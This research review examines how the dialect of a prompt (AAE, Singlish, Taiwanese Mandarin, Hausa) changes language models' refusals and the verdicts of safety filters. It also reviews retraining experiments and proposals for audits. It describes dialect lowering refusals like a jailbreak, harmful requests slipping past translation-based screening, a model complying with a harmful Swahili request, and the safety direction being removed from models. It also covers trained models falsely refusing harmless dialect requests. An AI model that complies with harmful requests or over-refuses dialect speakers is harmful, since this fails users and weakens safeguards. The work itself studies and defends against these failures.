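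Telling the models which dialect a tweet was in made the bias worse, which appears to contradict Hofmann and colleagues. However, the labels named a dialect rather than a race, and the models rated the tweet's content rather than its writer. A model could have learned to avoid negative statements about Black people without learning to avoid them about AAE. All three models are also well behind those available in late 2026.

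A model that associates AAE with aggression or crime should refuse AAE users more often, so these stereotypes don't explain a dialect jailbreak. Gemma's refusals did rise slightly for AAE, but the rise may be due to chance.

### Treating the task as a conversation

A biography may make the model more likely to treat the prompt as a personal task, so that it responds with a request for details when only an unfinished sentence follows. If so, an occupation-only biography should raise refusals about as much as the White biography did, and most of the refusals should disappear if the instruction clearly tells the model to complete a sentence.

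Neither test has results yet, but this explanation fits the replies better than a safety reaction does, because nearly all of Gemma's refusals were soft and some of its completions had a conversational tone.

The request for help can't be the whole cause. Both dialect instructions also say that the user needs help with "this", yet Gemma rarely asked those users for more information, so the self-introduction would have to matter more than the request. The explanation also doesn't predict the gap between Black and White users, whose biographies were otherwise identical, so at least part of that gap must have another cause.

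A model's activations offer a way to distinguish its requests for missing information from its safety refusals. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) calculated an activation direction for each of 11 sets of prompts that a model might decline, including harmful, incomplete and impossible requests. In Gemma-2-9B, the similarity between two directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. Safety refusals formed one cluster, and refusals due to missing information or a lack of ability formed another.

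Joad and colleagues then removed the safety direction from three models. Refusals on the safety benchmarks fell sharply, but the models still declined roughly 30–50% of the incomplete, unanswerable or impossible requests. Researchers could remove the safety direction from Gemma-3-12B, which is free to download, and repeat Haq and Saldías's biography prompts. If Gemma still asked for the full prompt as often as before, its safety training would probably not be the cause. If it stopped asking, the case for Haq and Saldías's interpretation would be much stronger.

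Joad and colleagues found that adding any of the 11 directions to a model's activations increased refusals of both harmful and harmless prompts. The choice of direction mainly affected the form of the refusal, such as a statement of policy or a request for clarification. They also analyzed smaller features within the activations and found a core that different kinds of refusal share. Safety training could therefore cause the word "Black" to activate that core, even if the model then politely asks for more text because the prompt is only a fragment. Gemma's soft refusals are evidence against a safety reaction, but they don't rule it out.

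### Failing to understand the dialect

A model that misreads a request may miss the reason to refuse it. If poor comprehension caused the fall in Gemma's refusals, its replies to dialect prompts should also have been worse, but Haq and Saldías found little sign of this. Completions for Singlish prompts were slightly closer to Wikipedia than those for the plain control, and completions for AAE prompts were only very slightly further away. Only a short instruction was in dialect, and the models evidently understood it well enough to finish the sentence.

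Poor comprehension would also be more likely to increase Gemma's soft refusals than to reduce them, because misunderstood requests should lead to more clarifying questions, but Gemma's responses to Singlish prompts included fewer of these questions.

Comprehension matters more when the whole request is in an unfamiliar variety. In the Nigerian Pidgin study, Llama 3.1 8B understood far fewer requests in Pidgin than in English and refused fewer of them. In Oppong and colleagues' study, native speakers reviewing the replies found some that repeated the prompt, switched to another language or contained corrupted Amharic script. But they also found a coherent, grammatical Swahili reply in which Mistral complied with a harmful request, which is hard to explain as misunderstanding.

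AAE is probably much easier for models than these languages. When AAE speakers rewrote standard reasoning problems, models still solved nearly nine-tenths as many as in the original wording. Models may therefore misunderstand some AAE requests, but not enough of them to make refusals almost disappear. A more direct test would ask the model to restate each AAE request in SAE, then compare refusals only for the requests it restated correctly.

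## Attempts to make safety behaviour consistent across dialects

If a safety system treats dialect differently because its training data contained little of it, adding more should shrink the difference. Researchers have tried this with filters and with language models. Their results also help test the poor-transfer explanation, which is that safety training in standard English carries over badly to other varieties.

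### Retraining a filter with more dialect

After auditing filters for image generators, Kim and colleagues retrained a small language model of the same design as NSFW-T, the filter whose false positives had doubled in AAE. They trained it on 90% of their descriptions and tested it on the rest, keeping all six versions of each description together so that no paraphrase of a test description appeared in the training data. The training sets were all the same size, about 4,150 descriptions, and differed only in their mix of varieties. They repeated each training run ten times from different random starting points.

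When trained only on Standard American English (SAE), the filter was 95.0% accurate on average, but only 68.2% accurate on the combination of language variety and harmfulness it handled worst (its worst-group accuracy). Its false positive rates for the five dialects differed from its rate for SAE by an average of 11.5 percentage points. Training it on equal shares of all six varieties removed the gap.

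| Training data | Training method | Worst-group accuracy (%) | False-positive gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE only | Ordinary | 68.2 | 11.5 |
| 99.5% SAE | Ordinary | 84.6 | 5.2 |
| 99.5% SAE | Group-balanced sampling | 90.8 | 3.0 |
| 99.5% SAE | GroupDRO | 91.5 | 2.9 |
| 99% SAE | Ordinary | 99.5 | 0.1 |
| Equal shares | Ordinary | 99.95 | 0.0 |

The gap almost vanished even when the training set was 99% SAE and contained only about 40 dialect descriptions, or eight per dialect. Kim and colleagues' results therefore show that training doesn't require balanced data, which they consider practically infeasible to collect for marginalized dialects.

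Real filters would probably need more than 40 examples, because this task was unusually easy. The harmful descriptions came from a safety benchmark and the harmless ones from photo captions, so the filter could partly tell them apart by source. GPT-5.4 also wrote the dialect versions in both the training and test data, so the filter may have learned GPT-5.4's version of AAE rather than the way people write it.

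Group-balanced sampling is a way to make fuller use of scarce dialect data. At 99.5% SAE, a random training batch of 100 examples contains, on average, half a dialect description. Group-balanced sampling instead draws equally from 12 groups, one for each combination of variety and harmfulness. Ten of those groups are in dialect, so about 83 of every 100 examples are in dialect, and the filter trains repeatedly on the same 20 or so dialect descriptions.

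GroupDRO uses the same batches but also concentrates training on the group with the largest errors. It reduced the false-positive gap by 2.3 points compared with ordinary training, and sampling alone reduced it by 2.2, so Kim and colleagues credit sampling with most of the gain. However, results varied so much between runs that even the 2.2 points could be due to chance. The drop from 11.5 points to 0.1 when 1% of the data was in dialect is much too large to be explained by that variation.

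The experiment shows that leaving dialect out of training can cause false positives. It does not explain why OpenAI's service missed more harmful descriptions in dialect, because the retrained filter caught them about equally well in every variety. Poor transfer from SAE made this filter stricter with dialect speakers, which is the opposite of a jailbreak.

### Safety training in Singlish

In *Safe at the Margins*, Lim, Khoo and colleagues (2025) trained versions of SEA-LION, a model adapted for Southeast Asia, to refuse harmful prompts containing Singlish. They put comments from Singaporean forums into templates, such as a request to continue a conversation between two Singaporeans. They used GPT-4o to write refusals for the harmful prompts and kept SEA-LION's own answers for the harmless ones. Each version trained on 25,000 examples, half of them with harmful prompts.

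They compared three training methods:

- Supervised fine-tuning teaches the model to imitate the example replies.
- Direct preference optimization (DPO) shows it pairs of replies and teaches it to prefer the better one. Only the harmful prompts had such pairs, so DPO used no harmless prompts.
- Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO) labels each reply as good or bad by itself, so it can use harmless prompts as well.

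The table gives results in percent for 12,500 harmful and 12,500 harmless test prompts.

| Training | Toxic replies to harmful prompts | Refusals of harmful prompts | False refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.5 | 9.3 | 0.2 |
| Fine-tuning | 9.8 | 98.5 | 1.2 |
| DPO | 7.4 | 92.7 | 69.4 |
| Fine-tuning, then DPO | 8.1 | 99.4 | 24.0 |
| Fine-tuning, then KTO | 8.7 | 99.6 | 1.0 |
| Fine-tuning, then KTO on harmful prompts only | 8.4 | 99.3 | 30.6 |

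The last two rows are the most informative because they differ only in the data. When Lim and colleagues left the harmless prompts out of the KTO stage, false refusals rose from 1.0% to 30.6%, while refusals of harmful prompts hardly changed. A developer who adds only harmful dialect examples could therefore produce a model that refuses harmless requests from dialect speakers.

The paper's abstract reports a 99% reduction in toxicity, but the fall from 50.5% to 8.7% is an 83% reduction. The true reduction may still be close to 99%. The best model refused 99.6% of harmful prompts, so at least 8.3% of its replies were counted as refusals but also classified as toxic. The toxicity classifier may have flagged refusals for repeating offensive Singlish terms, since GPT-4o had a list of such terms when it wrote the examples.

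The 1.0% figure for false refusals may be too low. Lim and colleagues used 21 templates for harmful comments but removed ten of them from the harmless set, because those ten often drew harmful replies even to harmless comments. The model could therefore have learned to refuse anything in those ten templates. If the test prompts also left out harmless comments in those templates, the test would have missed these false refusals.

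The training also reduced general ability. The best model's score for following instructions fell from 78.7 to 71.5, and the fine-tuning stage caused nearly all of the drop. The study shows that safety training can work in Singlish, but because it had no matched SAE prompts, it does not show that the model then treats Singlish and SAE alike.

### Moderation tools for Singapore

The Singapore government uses LionGuard 2, a small filter built for local speech, in its own AI services. The filter's training set has 26,207 texts, 78% of which are comments from local forums. Its developers also trained the same design on different data. The average F1 score was 80.3% with local comments alone, 45.3% with public English datasets alone, and 81.5% with both.

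Machine translation was a poor substitute for real local text. A version trained only on Singlish scored 50.9% on a Tamil benchmark, and adding machine-translated Malay and Tamil to the training data lowered the score to 23.1%. The developers suspect that the translations lost some of the toxicity or got the context wrong.

On the Singlish benchmark by Chua and colleagues, *LionGuard 2* scored 88.1% and OpenAI's service 64.0%. This is weaker evidence than it seems, partly because most texts in the benchmark are harmful, so the scores barely measure how often *LionGuard 2* blocks harmless Singlish. The same three language models labelled both *LionGuard 2*'s training data and the benchmark, which favors a filter trained on their labels. Chua and colleagues had also searched for texts that fooled OpenAI's service and four other filters, but not *LionGuard 2*.

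*SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025), a safety benchmark for Southeast Asia, adds that the Singlish texts come from forums and mostly show people talking to each other rather than to a chatbot. Chua and colleagues turned some of these texts into instructions, but a filter's results on forum comments may not carry over to requests.

In *SEA-Guard*, Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues (2026) built a filter for eight languages used in Southeast Asia, including English but not Singlish. They trained a simple classifier based only on which words a text contains, then removed the training examples it could label with confidence. This makes it harder for a filter to rely on single words. It could also help with dialect. If "lah" appeared mostly in harmful examples, removing the easily labelled ones could keep a filter from learning that the word is a sign of harm.

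### TWGuard and Taiwan's variety of Chinese

Taiwan's Mandarin has its own slang and often mixes in Taiwanese Hokkien, so filters trained on Chinese in general can misread it. Chu, Wang and Huang (2026), in *TWGuard*, retrained Meta's Llama Guard 3, an open safety filter, on 16,267 prompts from Taiwan, about 7% of them harmful. The prompts came from conversations with a Taiwanese chatbot and from a popular discussion board. A language model wrote about half of the harmful ones by altering harmless prompts.

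The original filter missed 58 of 133 harmful test prompts and wrongly flagged 14 of 532 harmless ones. TWGuard missed eight and wrongly flagged one, raising the F1 score from 67.6% to 96.5%. About 69% of the original filter's misses were "gossip-style" questions, a local convention for expressing hostility in the form of a question.

The filter also worked well with smaller training sets. Trained on 1,078 examples, half of them harmful, it missed three harmful prompts and wrongly flagged nine harmless ones. Chu and colleagues attribute TWGuard's lower false positive rate largely to the realistic share of harmful prompts in its training set. But TWGuard's training set was also far larger and contained many more harmless examples, so its size may matter as much as its balance. Either explanation fits the Singlish result, where harmless examples prevented false refusals.

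The false positive rate would probably be higher in everyday use. Chu and colleagues drew the harmless prompts from texts that existing filters had scored as low in toxicity, so the test contained few harmless prompts that look harmful. The test prompts also came from the same pool as the training prompts. They didn't test matched prompts in another variety of Mandarin, so the study measures improvement on Taiwanese prompts rather than equal treatment across varieties.

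### Rewriting prompts into standard English

A service could translate each prompt into Standard American English before passing it to its filter. This would cost less than retraining and would work with filters the service can't change.

Kim and colleagues unintentionally ran a partial test when they translated their dialect descriptions back into SAE. OpenAI's service rarely changed its verdict, but dialect had only slightly affected its verdicts to begin with. NSFW-T had much more room for improvement, but they did not include it in the check. The dialect descriptions were also GPT-5.4's rewrites of SAE text, which are probably easier to translate back than a speaker's own writing.

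The main risk is that the translation changes the meaning. Chua and colleagues found that most standard translation models either clean up toxic text or mistranslate local slang. If a safety check sees only a cleaned-up translation but the language model receives the original, a harmful request could get through. An overly literal translation could turn "jump down MRT track", a Singlish expression of frustration, into a statement about suicide. A service could miss fewer harmful prompts by flagging a prompt when either version looks harmful, but it would keep every false positive that the dialect version causes.

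*Same Facts, Different Remedy* (2026) offers a design for a proper test, although it studies decisions about complaints rather than safety. GPT-4o-mini rewrites 500 complaints, each written in 36 styles, into plain, neutral English before a model decides on them. The design also includes versions with stronger and weaker facts, to check that decisions still depend on the facts after rewriting. A safety test would need the same check with harmful and harmless versions of a request.

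Even when a translation is accurate, if the model answers it instead of the original, the user may get a reply in a style they didn't choose, and details such as the habitual "be" may be lost. It would be safer to use the translation only for screening.

### Leaving out irrelevant identity

A chatbot that stores facts about its users could leave out a user's race when it is irrelevant to the request. In the experiment by Haq and Saldías, Gemma's refusal rate was 24 points lower without the Black biography, but removing the biography removes more than race. The 8.3-point gap between the Black and White biographies is a more cautious estimate of how much leaving out race would reduce refusals.

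Deciding which identity details are irrelevant is difficult. A Black user who asks about a rash may need to know how it looks on dark skin, and a Muslim user may want religious advice. A system that always removes these details would give such users worse answers. A system that decides case by case could make biased decisions of its own, so users should be able to see and change which details it includes.

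Haq and Saldías did not test a system that chooses when to include a user's identity. Such a system also would not help users whose dialect suggests an identity, because their wording stays in the prompt.

### Reporting refusals by dialect

Kim and colleagues argue that developers should report both a safety system's accuracy and how well it handles dialect. An average can hide a serious problem, as it did for their SAE-only filter.

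Audits of this kind are feasible. The *Global Index on Responsible AI* (2026) cites Singapore's AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge as an example of testing across languages and cultures. But developers still have to fix the problems an audit finds, and none of the audits described here measured whether publishing the results led developers to change their systems.

Dialect speakers have to write and check the prompts, and some of that work exposes them to abusive text about their own communities. Developers should pay them for it. Developers also shouldn't collect the data by guessing users' dialects from their private conversations, since this would create a new record of users' likely race or origin. They can avoid that problem by using volunteers and purpose-written prompts.

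An audit that reports only refusals can be badly misleading. In *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages*, Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues (2026) tested a small Qwen model in Hausa, a West African language. Before any Hausa safety training, the model refused all 500 harmful prompts and only 9.6% of 200 harmless ones. Those refusal rates look excellent, but 96.2% of its replies to the harmful prompts were of low quality, and it scored only 0.26 out of 1 for helpfulness on the harmless ones. It often failed to address the Hausa prompt at all.

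Training improved some measures but worsened others. Fine-tuning on 3,000 examples made refusals more fluent but raised false refusals to 40.5%. Adding DPO cut false refusals to 11%, but nearly all refusals were low-quality again. An audit should therefore report refusals of harmless requests, harmful answers to harmful requests, and answer quality, each by dialect.

### Why dialect should not count as a warning sign

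If some models give more harmful answers in dialect, developers could make a filter flag dialect prompts more readily, but this could also block many more harmless prompts. NSFW-T already treats AAE roughly this way. If 7% of 1,000 AAE prompts were harmful, about the share in TWGuard's training data, then at NSFW-T's rates the filter would catch about 12 more harmful prompts than if the same prompts were in SAE. It would also block about 156 more harmless ones, or 13 for each additional harmful prompt caught.

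The real ratio would probably be worse, because most people's requests are harmless far more than 93% of the time. People with harmful intentions could also avoid the extra suspicion by writing in SAE. Ordinary speakers could do the same, but they would have to give up their own way of writing to get the same service. Chua and colleagues warn that over-blocking puts this pressure on Singlish speakers.

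Developers can train a filter on dialect without teaching it to flag text for being in dialect. The retraining experiments suggest that they should include harmless dialect examples as well as harmful ones, so that dialect alone does not predict the label.

### Fewer refusals and less softened answers

Equal or lower refusal rates are not enough to make a model fair across dialects. A model that never refuses would meet that target without protecting any users from harmful answers. Refusals can also fall in one dialect because safety training does not work in it, which leaves its speakers more exposed to harmful answers.

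In *Who Pays More for Safety?*, Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026) found this problem in languages other than English. They compared four models with versions that had the refusal direction removed, using harmless questions that sound sensitive. GPT-5-mini judged which version's answer was more helpful. For Qwen3, safety training seemed to reduce helpfulness very little in some languages, but it also protected users of those languages less.

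Yoon and colleagues also found losses in helpfulness that refusal rates would miss. On two of their three question sets, differences in refusals were close to zero in most cases, yet safety training still reduced helpfulness more in other languages than in English. When both versions answered, the answers differed mainly in how practical and complete they were. The study didn't test dialects, but it supports the view that softened answers can harm users, because someone who gets a vague reply loses information and may not realize it.

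On this view, the blunter answers that Haq and Saldías found for dialect prompts are an improvement. Models tended to describe their subjects slightly less negatively than Wikipedia did, so a somewhat more negative answer could be closer to Wikipedia's description.

The opposing view is that softening sometimes protects people from hostile claims about their own community. Even a small difference could matter if it recurs across many conversations.

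Softening makes an answer less accurate if it removes a fact such as a politician's criminal conviction, but it improves an answer if it only removes a gratuitous insult. The regard score used by Haq and Saldías can't distinguish these cases, because both omissions make a text less negative. Reviewers would have to compare the facts and hostile remarks in the answers across dialects.
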